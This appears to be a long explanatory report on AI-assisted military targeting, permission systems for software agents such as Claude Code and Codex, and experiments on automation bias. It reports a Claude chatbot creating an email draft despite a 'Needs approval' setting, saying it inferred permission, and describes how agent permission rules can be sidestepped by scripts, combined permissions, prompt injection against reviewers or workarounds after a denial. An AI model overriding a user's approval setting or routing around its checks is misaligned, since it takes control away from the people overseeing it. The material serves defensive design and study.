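There are good reasons to treat autonomous weapons and decision-support systems separately. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can cause harm directly, while one by a decision-support system causes harm only if people act on it. The legal concern with weapons is whether users can foresee and control their effects, while with decision support it is that people may rely on the software too heavily and approve its output passively. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026)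 also examines AI in weapons separately from AI that supports missions and logistics. The two kinds of system need different tests as well, because a test range can show where a missile lands, but finding out whether officers challenge bad advice requires testing them together with the software.

The separation is less convincing as an argument that advice is harmless. Leaving a target off the screen can hurt civilians as well as the war effort. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, the law requires the attacker to choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. If the software shows a launcher beside a clinic and omits one in an empty field, the officer doesn't learn about the target that would endanger fewer civilians.

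### Should the commanding software count as a weapon?

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande's CSIS proposal to count such software as an autonomous weapon system draws on the war in Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions. Ukraine uses about 400 types of drone. Its Delta software, which began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers, now combines data from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilian reports, and helps keep drones out of one another's way. Bondar and Mande expect such software eventually to make decisions at every stage from detection to the choice of weapon.

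The UN text may already cover some systems that send orders straight to weapons, because it refers to weapons combined with "functionally integrated technological components". Sari reads this to mean that the component that selects the target does not have to be inside the munition. A server program that picks targets for a hundred drones could therefore be part of an autonomous weapon system.

The CSIS proposal is less clear about the software armies mostly use today. Its formal definition would exclude Maven as long as an officer approves each strike. Yet Bondar and Mande also write that the directive would cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Taken literally, this wording could include a program that sorts satellite images or schedules fuel deliveries. If the Pentagon's most senior officials had to review every such program, they would be overwhelmed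 or the review would become a formality.

The Senate's version of the annual defence bill suggests a more practical solution. It requires human judgment when AI is used to plan attacks, so it could cover advisory software without calling it a weapon. A separate review of such software could examine what it leaves out, how often users overrule it and whether they can see the rejected candidate targets. Weapons tests do not normally provide this evidence, so the military would need to collect it from real users.

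### The doctrine approved in April 2026

Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, summarises a Bloomberg report on a revised US "Joint Targeting" doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April but has not published. Under the earlier approach, a human operator initiates each action. The new doctrine envisages systems in which AI could start some steps while a person supervises.

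A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Bloomberg that the revision had taken several years and drew on lessons from operations and advances in AI. A defence official said that the Pentagon's AI tools do not autonomously select and strike targets, and that military leaders still decide whether to use force. Schogol (2026) reports in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that other commanders have offered similar assurances.

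The U.S. Air Force's unclassified *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) shows part of the wider revision. It lists among the 1 May releases a new edition of the service's targeting doctrine, which incorporates updates from the joint text, including 50 revised definitions. The edition also adds requirements for reducing civilian harm and defines "target custody". The summary does not mention AI, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Bloomberg's account.

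The AI's influence over target selection depends on which steps it may start, and "AI starts and a person supervises" could describe all three of the following cases. If the AI detects the heat of a rocket launch and turns a satellite towards the spot, it is carrying out a delegated search, and a mistake wastes some satellite time. If it then adds a vehicle to the target list, it has begun to shape the commander's choice. If it assigns a drone and prepares the strike unless an officer objects, it has gone from advising to acting subject to a veto, which is the step from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

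The official's assurance can also be true but incomplete. Officers do select the targets if "select" means making the final choice, but software already does part of the narrowing that leads up to it.

### Several lines in place of one

Dividing target selection into smaller decisions helps task-level delegation, which is more precise than letting the machine navigate while a person decides. A commander can let software detect vehicles, have an analyst judge the sources, have a lawyer advise on the legal category and require a crew to confirm the individual target. Someone is responsible for each task, and a later check can catch an error before it kills anyone.

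Target selection has no single point at which to draw the line between navigation and consequential decisions. Searching affects how reliable a match is, and tracking keeps an approval attached to the right vehicle. The people who write a target profile make a consequential decision months before a pilot sees anything. A rule that covers only the final approval would miss these choices.

Several checks also give less protection if they share the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 civilian vehicles enter the process and the first of three checks wrongly passes 200 of them. If the other two checks are independent and each wrongly passes 20% of the vehicles that reach it, 40 get through the second check and 8 through the third. If the later checkers instead mostly trust the label from the first and wrongly pass 90%, 180 get through the second check and 162 through the third, about twenty times as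 many as with independent checks.

An integrated system is more likely to carry an early mistake through the later steps. If one model detects the vehicle, compares the sources and ranks the target, each later step may seem to confirm its first mistake. Splitting target selection into smaller tasks would protect people only if the military gave some of the checkers a different source of information, such as the original video or a second sensor, and the power to bring back a vehicle that the software had discarded.

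## How permission systems for software agents work

A software agent's actions pass through a series of checks, as a target does, but software can carry out nearly all of them. To open a file or send an email, the model at the centre of an agent has to produce a tool call, a request that names a tool and what to do with it. The program around the model uses permission rules to determine whether to carry out the request. Each rule allows an action, blocks it or makes the agent ask first.

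### One upload, step by step

Suppose a bookkeeper has an agent working in a folder of invoices, and the agent tries to upload invoices.csv to an outside website. Two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, would handle the upload differently.

In Claude Code the request meets the following checks, according to developer documentation from Anthropic:

1. Hooks, which are small programs that the user or an employer has installed, can block the upload outright.
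2. A matching deny rule stops it, even in the mode that skips nearly every other check.
3. A matching ask rule sends it to a person, or to a program acting for one, for confirmation.
4. The session's permission mode then applies. In Manual mode, a person has to approve any upload that no allow rule covers. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier approves or blocks it.
5. If the command runs in a sandbox, the operating system limits which files and websites it can reach.

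Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that most interactive sessions now start in auto mode, where a classifier checks the agent's actions. Reading files and editing them inside the working folder mostly skip this check. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the agent goes back to asking a person for approval.

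The sandbox matters because a rule covers only the actions that the permission system recognises. A deny rule that protects a folder called "secrets" stops the agent's own file tools and common shell commands from writing there. But if the agent runs a script that opens the folder itself, the rule has no effect and only the operating system can stop the script. Instructions given in conversation are weaker still. If the bookkeeper types "don't upload anything", the classifier treats that as a reason to block uploads, but it rereads the instruction from the conversation each time, and the instruction can disappear when the agent condenses a long conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

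Codex runs the agent in a sandbox where, by default, it can write only inside its workspace and has no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The agent must therefore request approval to run the upload. The request goes to the user or, if the user has turned on a feature called Auto-review, to a separate reviewing model. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox stays the same. After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to use a workaround to get the same result. If the review fails or times out, the upload does not run.

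*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of auto-review inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

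A person was therefore told about three actions in 10,000. That is reassuring for uploads, which the sandbox blocks without relying on anyone's judgement, but less so for the work that leads up to a decision. An agent can misread a contract or add up invoices wrongly without leaving the sandbox, and the payment it later requests will be based on that mistake.

### By tool, by consequence or by reversibility

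A designer can decide which actions need permission by the tool or command the agent uses, by what the action would do, or by whether anyone could undo it. These criteria can give different answers for the same action, as a few invented cases show.

| Action | By tool | By consequence | By reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a draft the agent wrote a minute ago | Ask, because it is a delete command | Proceed, because nobody loses anything | Proceed, because the agent can write it again |
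| Read the payroll file | Proceed, because it is a read tool | Ask, because the data are private | Proceed, because nothing changes |
| Email a supplier to say thank you | Ask, because it is a send tool | Proceed, if the content is harmless | Ask, because nobody can unsend it |
| Pay £4,000 for a refundable booking | Ask, because it is a payment tool | Ask, because of the amount | Proceed, because the money can come back |

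Rules about tools are the easiest to check, since a user can read them in advance and a simple program can apply them. A rule can let Codex run only one named set of software tests, but a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" allows whatever a Python program can do, which is almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had written rules this broad. Claude Code ignores such rules in auto mode. Codex always requires approval for a connected tool labelled as destructive, which works only if the tool's developer has labelled it honestly.

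Rules about consequences come closer to what people care about. In Claude Code, the command that sends code to a shared repository can be routine or a serious leak, depending on whether the repository is private or public. The classifier therefore checks the destination, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But these rules require something to judge each case, and it will sometimes be wrong. In OpenAI's tests on artificial cases, its reviewer stopped 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user had asked for.

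Software can often check whether an action is reversible. Before a command that would discard a programmer's unsaved changes, Claude Code checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier. By default, the classifier also blocks the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, but lets it delete jobs it started itself. This approach is weak at protecting privacy, because reading the payroll file changes nothing on the computer, but a person who has seen a salary can't be made to forget it. Both products sensibly mix all three approaches, though this makes it harder for a user to predict when the agent will stop.

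### Tiring prompts or opaque review

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions, nearly all of them research papers. Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026.

The proposals mostly share three goals: little work for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and enforcement that follows fixed logic or a person's choice instead of a model's judgement. Twelve proposals kept the user's work low, eleven had formal rules and twelve had such enforcement, but none fully achieved all three. The goals conflict. A user can write "Don't share anything sensitive" in seconds, but a simple program cannot enforce that rule until it is translated, usually by a model.

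The commercial agents tended towards one of two extremes. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and users could not approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail freely. The Claude chatbot, set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They could stop this behaviour only by cutting off Claude's access to the tool. Codex did better. Its switch for automatic review was visible and off by default, though it applied to every tool at once.

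The problem in the Claude example is that a setting called "Needs approval" did not always require approval, and a user who relied on it had no way of knowing. The example involved only a draft email, which is harmless by almost any standard, so it shows little about danger. Prompting for every action would match the setting's name, but people tire of the prompts and approve too much.

The commercial agents have since moved further towards automatic review. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview, Claude Code still asked for approval by default before every file edit and command. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Automatic review is partly transparent, because OpenAI publishes its reviewer's default policy and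 Claude Code users can print the classifier's rules. But users who know a model's instructions may still not know how it will apply them to a new action, such as an upload.

### Two harmless permissions that publish the payroll

Permission rules that are each reasonable can together allow an agent to do harm. Suppose a bookkeeper's agent may read the payroll file, which it needs to close the month's accounts, and may post in a channel the whole company reads, which it needs to announce that it has finished. If someone in the channel asks why the wage bill went up, the agent can reply with everyone's salary without breaking either rule.

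Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, state the general principle that authorising every step is necessary but not sufficient to authorise the whole sequence. Their example is an office that lets the same person draft and approve payments, but not do both in one transaction. Similarly, a rule that allows any payment under £100 also allows fifty payments of £90, which total £4,500. The remedy is an extra condition on the sequence, such as a limit on the total.

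The most direct way to protect the payroll is to control where information may flow. Several of the systems Michael and Roesner surveyed do this with labels. The payroll file is labeled "private" and the company channel is labeled "public". Once the agent has read the file, anything it writes afterwards also counts as private, and a simple program blocks private material from going to a public place. This check doesn't require interpreting salary data, and it works the same way whether the agent was careless or an attacker had tricked it.

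Labels make the agent less useful. After reading the payroll, it can't post even "The accounts are closed" unless a person or a trusted program removes the label. Someone also has to attach the labels, and in the surveyed systems users could often label their own request but not outside data or tools.

A cruder method is to limit which sites the agent can reach. When OpenAI uses Codex itself, it allows the sites it expects the agent to need, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, according to its *Running Codex safely*. This would stop an upload to a stranger's server, but the company's own message channel would probably be on the approved list, so the agent could still post there.

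A reviewing model can also try to catch the leak, and the two companies show it different information. Claude Code leaves file reads and the contents of whatever the agent has read out of its requests to the classifier, so hostile text in a document cannot influence the classifier directly. The classifier then has to recognise the salaries from the outgoing message alone. OpenAI's reviewer receives relevant tool outputs, which makes it easier to connect the message with the file but also exposes the reviewer to any hostile text in those outputs.

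The last option is to set permissions for a whole task. The agent could have access to the payroll but not the channel while it closes the accounts, and the reverse while it makes announcements, with no memory carried from one task to the other. This is the tidiest solution when the tasks are known in advance. It fits poorly with a request like "sort out month-end", where the agent works out the tasks as it goes.

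Software agents navigate by reading. A permission system that lets an agent read freely and guards only the actions that follow must compensate when it checks those actions, because what the agent has read determines which messages are dangerous.

### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb call the set of actions that an agent may take without asking its delegation envelope. The envelope takes account of both how likely an action is to be authorised and how much harm it could do. Slightly simplified, it is:

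D = { a ∈ A : p(a) ≥ α(R(a)) }

Here A is the set of actions available to the agent. For each action a, p(a) is the estimated probability that the action is authorised, and R(a) is its severity. The threshold α(R(a)) is the probability required at that severity, and it never falls as severity increases. An action is in the envelope if p(a) is at least α(R(a)).

Suppose the agent is about to move an invoice to another folder and pay a supplier, and each action has an estimated 0.95 probability of being authorised. The agent moves the invoice because the threshold for that action is 0.70, but it must refer the payment to a person because the threshold there is 0.99.

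An action is authorised only if it fits what the user meant, rests on acceptable evidence, uses a permitted method and falls within the agent's authority. If each of these four conditions independently has a 0.95 chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. That is above a 0.70 threshold, but reaching 0.99 overall would require a probability of about 0.9975 for each condition.

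Armesto and Kolb do not say how to choose the thresholds. One simple way is to compare the cost of interrupting a person, c, with the expected harm of proceeding without asking. If p is the probability that the action is authorised and h is the harm an unauthorised action would do, the expected harm is (1 − p) × h. This is less than c when p is above 1 − c/h, which is therefore the threshold. If an interruption costs £3, the threshold is 0.70 for an action that could do £10 of harm and 0.99 for one that could do £300. The calculation assumes that the person always answers correctly, and asking is less worthwhile if they are less reliable.

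The formula evaluates each action separately, so it does not solve the payroll problem. If ten independent steps each have an estimated 0.95 probability of being authorised, every step clears a threshold of 0.70, but the probability that all ten are authorised is only about 0.60. Armesto and Kolb therefore add a separate condition for sequences. Their paper is a proposal without experiments, and both are executives at a company that develops agent software.

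### Who supplies the estimate

The agent doing the work is a poor choice to decide whether its own actions should be approved. Trębacz and colleagues point out that an agent built to complete tasks is under pressure to treat an approval as an obstacle. Codex therefore gives the decision to a separate reviewer with a narrower job.

That reviewer uses risk categories instead of a published probability, but the result resembles an envelope. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed if policy allows them. High-risk actions also need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the reviewer denies critical-risk actions whatever the user has said. In the notation above, no estimate can reach the threshold for a critical action.

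Replacing the categories with numbers would not necessarily make the system more exact. Dykstra (2026) notes in *Accountable partial understanding* that the confidence AI systems express is only weakly related to their reliability. An estimate of 0.95 is useful only if about 95 in 100 actions with that score are authorised. Checking this is feasible for moving files but hard for payments at 0.99, where a sample of a hundred would contain only about one error. Dangerous actions are also rare in ordinary use, which is why OpenAI had to test its reviewer on artificial ones.

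An attacker can also try to raise the estimate. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents against 72 prompt injection scenarios in July 2026, with ten attempts at each. OpenAI's Auto-review cut the attacks' success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% had succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without a reviewer, so most of the gap between the companies comes from the models, and the test's best evidence for automatic review is the improvement in OpenAI's figure. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

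Dykstra adds that a colleague who signs off a payment can be questioned and disciplined, but nobody is responsible for a model's approval unless the organisation has decided who is. Whoever sets the thresholds would be a reasonable choice, since that person decides how uncertain the agent may be and still act.

### Tiers of authority and handovers between agents

A team that distrusts probabilities can sort actions into tiers by hand. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) sets out three: actions the agent may take alone, actions it may only propose, and actions it may never take. Its main example is a group of agents that prepare hospital patients for discharge. The agents may read the patient's chart and compare medication lists on their own. They may draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve. They may never sign a discharge order,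 send instructions to the patient or change a standing prescription.

The tiers are easy to read, and a hospital could test whether the software follows them. Arora and colleagues also want the team to write down when the agent must stop, for example if information has been missing from a chart for two hours. Before choosing an agent, they want the team to show that something simpler would not work, and they reject an agent for reviewing program code on those grounds. The framework draws on advice from two experienced practitioners and has not yet been tested in a real hospital. Like the drone's pilot, a clinician who approves a draft sees only the information the agents select.

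When agents pass work to other agents, someone also has to decide which rights go with it. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes that rights should narrow at every handover, a property called attenuation. If the bookkeeper lets an agent edit proposals but not budgets, any agent it recruits may edit some or all of those proposals, but never a budget. Each grant can carry conditions, such as an expiry time or a requirement to work inside the company network, and the system checks the whole chain of grants whenever an agent acts.

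Ordinary login tokens, like those that let an app use your calendar, work badly for this because their contents are fixed when they are issued. Making permissions expire would also help with old ones that linger. Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and that Claude Cowork gave users no way to withdraw a session's access to a folder.

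Current products only partly prevent rights from widening when one agent hands work to another. If a Claude Code session is in plan mode, which allows planning but not changes, any helper agent it starts is bound by the same mode. But a developer can give a helper more freedom to edit files than a main session in Manual mode has.

Even strictly narrowed permissions only limit what an agent can access; they don't ensure that it has understood the job. Tomašev and colleagues warn that in a long chain where each agent accepts any instruction that looks technically safe, a small misunderstanding can pass from the first agent to the last. Private information can spread the same way. Suppose the payroll agent can't access the company channel and the announcements agent can't access the payroll. If the payroll agent sends the announcements agent a summary that includes salaries, and the announcements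 agent posts it, both have stayed within their permissions. In auto mode, Claude Code's classifier reviews messages between agents and the report a helper sends back, but when it flags a report, the main agent still receives the text with a warning attached.

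## Experiments on people supervising automated advice

An approval step protects people only if the person approving catches some of the machine's mistakes. Real mistakes are rare and hard to count, so researchers give volunteers a machine that fails at chosen moments and record who notices.

The volunteers can make two kinds of error, both forms of automation bias. In an error of omission, the machine fails to flag something and the person misses it too, as when the drone's software doesn't mark a launcher and the pilot watching the same video overlooks it. In an error of commission, the person follows the machine's wrong advice even though other information contradicts it, as when the software labels a school bus as a launcher and the pilot fires.

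### A flight task with a fallible assistant

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes how 80 students each completed eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep two symbols aligned and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map.

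Half the students also had a computerised assistant that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told them that the assistant could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. Of the 100 events, the assistant failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

| Average per student | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six it did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
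| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | None given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the assistant missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for the other group. They also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

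The students with the assistant did better overall, although Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) said the results should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. The assistant prevented about eleven errors per student and caused about six. On these figures, people would be better off without it if the errors it caused were, on average, more than about 1.8 times as harmful as the ones it prevented. Software that finds more launchers but causes a few strikes on buses could easily do more harm than good.

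Students guessed that the assistant was about 82% reliable, when it was 94% reliable, and they still followed it, so too much trust doesn't fully explain their errors. Those who said the assistant let them offload responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that they had stopped treating the checking as their job. Warning people that the software is fallible is therefore a weak safeguard, since these students had been warned and mostly believed the warning.

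Professional pilots have more training and more to lose, but they made the same kinds of error. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots used to highly computerised cockpits through simulated flights with planted failures. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. If an investigator asks a drone pilot whether the picture matched the label, the pilot may sincerely remember a match that wasn't there.

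### Crossing from analysis to choice

These experiments compared people with and without a machine's help. Deciding which tasks to delegate also requires knowing whether the danger increases at a particular point as the machine takes over more of the work. The best evidence on this is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, on which Wickens and colleagues base the lumberjack effect.

The original experiments rarely reported how large their effects were, so the meta-analysis ranked the designs in each experiment from least to most automated, then ranked their results, treating them as tied if the difference was not statistically significant. It compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, a correlation that is +1 when the orders match exactly, −1 when one is the reverse of the other and 0 when they are unrelated.

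| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by the operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The first two rows show the lumberjack effect. The workload figure combines conflicting results. Six experiments found that automation reduced workload, four found no difference and two found a strong increase. The evidence on situation awareness is also mixed. Five experiments found that it got worse with more automation, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

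Six of the 18 experiments compared designs on either side of the line between analysing information and choosing an action, the second and third stages of the four-stage model. In those six, the correlation with routine performance was stronger, at +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The researchers concluded that people are much more vulnerable to failures once a machine makes some or all of the choice. If people's ability to take over after a breakdown is a serious concern, they advise keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions. They found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks.

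This is the most direct support in the human factors literature for a boundary at the decision, but the correlation of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it appears. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the figure summarises two results. The authors also looked for the boundary after they had seen the data. And a correlation between rankings shows how consistently performance fell, but not how far, so two experiments in which more automation always made recovery 1% slower would give a figure of −1.

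The meta-analysis also doesn't fully match the drone case. In it, "breakdown" means that the automation stopped and people had to do the job by hand, as when the recognition software goes blank and the pilot has to search the video alone. A confident wrong label is a different failure. The meta-analysis counted errors of omission and commission under situation awareness, where the average correlation was only −0.29 and the authors advised caution.

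Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such averages apply to complex work and would rather draw design principles from studying complex systems directly.

### Choosing a missile

An experiment for the US Navy tested the same boundary by giving people wrong automated advice. The Navy wanted an operator to redirect Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight, with up to 128 in the air during one strike. When a new target appeared, the operator would have to decide which missile to send.

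In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain gave 64 engineering students a printed table of missiles and targets. Each student made one decision with the table alone and another with the table and a computer's ranking of three candidate missiles. For half of the students, the ranking was wrong because the algorithm could not take into account a piece of intelligence that the students had.

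Students decided significantly faster with the ranking, and they were just as fast when it was wrong and conflicted with the intelligence. The ranking did not make their answers more accurate overall, and they made significantly more mistakes when it was wrong than when it was right.

Cummings and Guerlain cite a similar result from Sarter and Schroeder (2001), who tested pilots dealing with ice on an aircraft in flight. Pilots with correct advice did better than pilots with none, but pilots with wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder recommended that an aid that isn't perfectly reliable should display the state of the aircraft rather than tell the pilot what to do.

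The Tomahawk designers did much the same. In their next prototype, the computer still ruled out missiles that lacked the fuel or the right warhead, but it no longer ranked the rest. Each student had made only one aided decision, on paper, which is weak evidence for designing a weapon, and Cummings and Guerlain presented the change as a cautious first step. Their division of work is still sensible. A rule about fuel is easy to state and check, so an operator loses little by leaving it to the computer. Ruling out thirty-seven vehicles because they don't look like launchers is also filtering, but the judgement is much less certain.

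### Friend or enemy

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest military experiment, in which 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and could change their answer.

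Reliance on the AI rose and then fell with people's knowledge and experience of AI. Those with the least had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer after its advice. The chance peaked at 25% among people with some background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident.

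The curve measures how often people changed their minds, not how often the AI misled them. The experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random, so a person who corrected a mistake counts the same as one who abandoned a right answer. The expert end of the curve is also uncertain, because only 25 people answered both AI-knowledge questions correctly.

Many participants could barely do the task. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing can reasonably take advice from a source described as extensively tested, so what looks like automation bias may be the response of people who can't judge the answer themselves. A pilot who can't tell a launcher from a lorry would be in the same position.

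Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. They looked for bias in the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the comparison group in 18.2%. Both rates appear to include rounds in which the person had already made the same mistake, so the rate of switching was probably higher among people who started with the right answer.

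The cadets also rightly considered how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, whether AI or human, was described as well tested. The public group made almost no distinction.

Military education may explain the difference, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%. The estimates adjust for practice scores but not for every other difference between the groups. The cadets volunteered for a small course bonus, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did and after chatbots had become common.

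### Ignoring good advice

Besides following bad advice, people sometimes reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than their own judgement. This error, called algorithm aversion, can also be fatal. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system aboard the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

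Kahn and colleagues report aversion in about 45% of trials in both groups, far more often than automation bias. That figure can't be the rate at which people rejected good advice. The AI was right in about half of the trials, so 45% of all trials would mean that people rejected around nine in ten pieces of good advice. The count probably includes people whose first answer was already right, so they had nothing to change. The experiment is therefore better evidence about following wrong advice than about rejecting right advice.

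Stronger evidence of aversion comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested a detailed replica of an AI system used in military targeting. According to the abstract, reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026) by the security writer Schneier, two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong evidence of aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The Australian Army ran realistic simulations of decisions to use lethal force, and the Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* suggests that people may sometimes give an AI system's data no weight.

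Students followed 65% of a machine's wrong instructions, while soldiers distrusted a machine that proposed a strike. A plausible explanation is that the students were busy. They had a joystick to control and gauges to watch, and obeying the assistant saved effort on a trivial button press. A soldier who reads a single proposal to kill people has good reason to stop and think. If so, the danger with the drone is greatest when approvals become routine and the pilot has other work to do.

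Distrust of an AI system can be reasonable. Preferring a human analyst is an error only if the AI is at least as reliable, and the law requires extra caution when civilians are at risk.

None of these military experiments tested advice from a language model. Their participants saw a label or a targeting recommendation, whereas a language model can also argue fluently for its advice and answer an officer's objections. That could help the officer find flaws in the advice, or it could make a wrong answer more convincing. The error rates from these experiments may not apply to officers who use language models, and there is little basis yet for saying whether those officers would make more errors or fewer.

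In a recent civilian experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) did find both errors in the same people. Participants checked facts online with the help of an AI system's predictions. On average, they gave the predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. But when the AI was confident, they also put in less effort, letting its predictions replace some of their own checking.

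### Which remedies worked

Skitka ran a second experiment with the same flight task and 144 students to test several safeguards. Half of the crews were single students and half were pairs, in which a co-pilot shared the monitoring while doing arithmetic. Some crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. In training, some were told they *could* check the assistant, some were told they *must*, and some were also taught about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them.

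Only the last kind of training significantly reduced the average number of wrong instructions followed, from 3.84 out of six with the standard training to 2.59. With the order to verify, the average was 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. The second crew member and the on-screen reminder made no difference, and nothing reduced errors of omission.

These results give reason to doubt that adding a second approver or a warning label will fix a weak approval step. They also show that training has limits, since even the best-trained crews followed 43% of the wrong instructions, although the right answer was in plain view.

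When Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, the warning had no significant effect. But pilots who felt accountable, whatever they had been told, were more likely to check the automation and less likely to make errors. Feeling accountable may have made these pilots careful, or they may have felt accountable because they were already careful. Either way, naming an officer as accountable for a strike identifies someone to blame afterwards, but it may do little to make that officer check the target.

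Explanations are harder to judge. In the Israeli experiments, they reduced aversion and encouraged people to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully. Reducing aversion helps if the system is usually right, but it may also lead people to accept wrong advice. A fair test therefore has to include some wrong recommendations and count how many people catch them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get people to verify the advice independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust.

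Deciding before seeing the advice looks promising because it forces the person to form an independent view. Horowitz and Kahn's participants all did this, and so did the cadets, who rarely followed wrong advice. But every participant answered first, so there is no comparison group to show how much the order helped. The method would be easy to try on the drone. The software could hide its label for a few seconds while the pilot records what the vehicle appears to be. The military would get a record of every disagreement between the pilot and the software, but the method takes time and can't help with vehicles that the pilot never sees.

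Agarwal and colleagues make the more radical proposal of automating the cases where the AI is confident, because people add little to them. Only uncertain cases would go to people, along with the AI's prediction. This challenges task-level delegation because it would draw the line between easy and hard cases of the same task. The approach suits fact-checking, where a wrong answer can be corrected. For strikes, it would remove the human check on confident mistakes, such as taking a decoy built to look exactly like a launcher for a real one. It would also require the military to know that the system's confidence is justified in places where nobody has tested the system.

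### What a laboratory leaves out

The error rates in these experiments vary too much to predict how often a person supervising a real weapon would follow wrong advice. Suppose a drone's software wrongly marks 20 of 1,000 civilian vehicles as launchers. A pilot who followed wrong advice as often as Skitka's first group would approve 13 mistaken strikes, while one who followed it as often as the cadets would approve one or two.

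The machines in these experiments also fail far more often than a targeting system in service, which might go for weeks without an obvious mistake. Skitka's assistant erred on 12 events out of 100 in little more than an hour, and the AI in the aircraft task was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more automation errors with a machine that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. People may therefore make more of these errors with a good system late in a long deployment than they did in the laboratory. An experienced crew may make fewer, since the students, the cadets and the members of the public in the aircraft task had only just learned what to do.

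Real officers work under pressures that no experimenter has reproduced. Students in a flight simulator could overrule the assistant without risking their careers. A former senior military official told Washington Technology (*The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, 2026) that after about two weeks of a conflict, forces run out of listed targets and commanders start demanding more. An officer who rejects too many recommendations then has to explain the delay.

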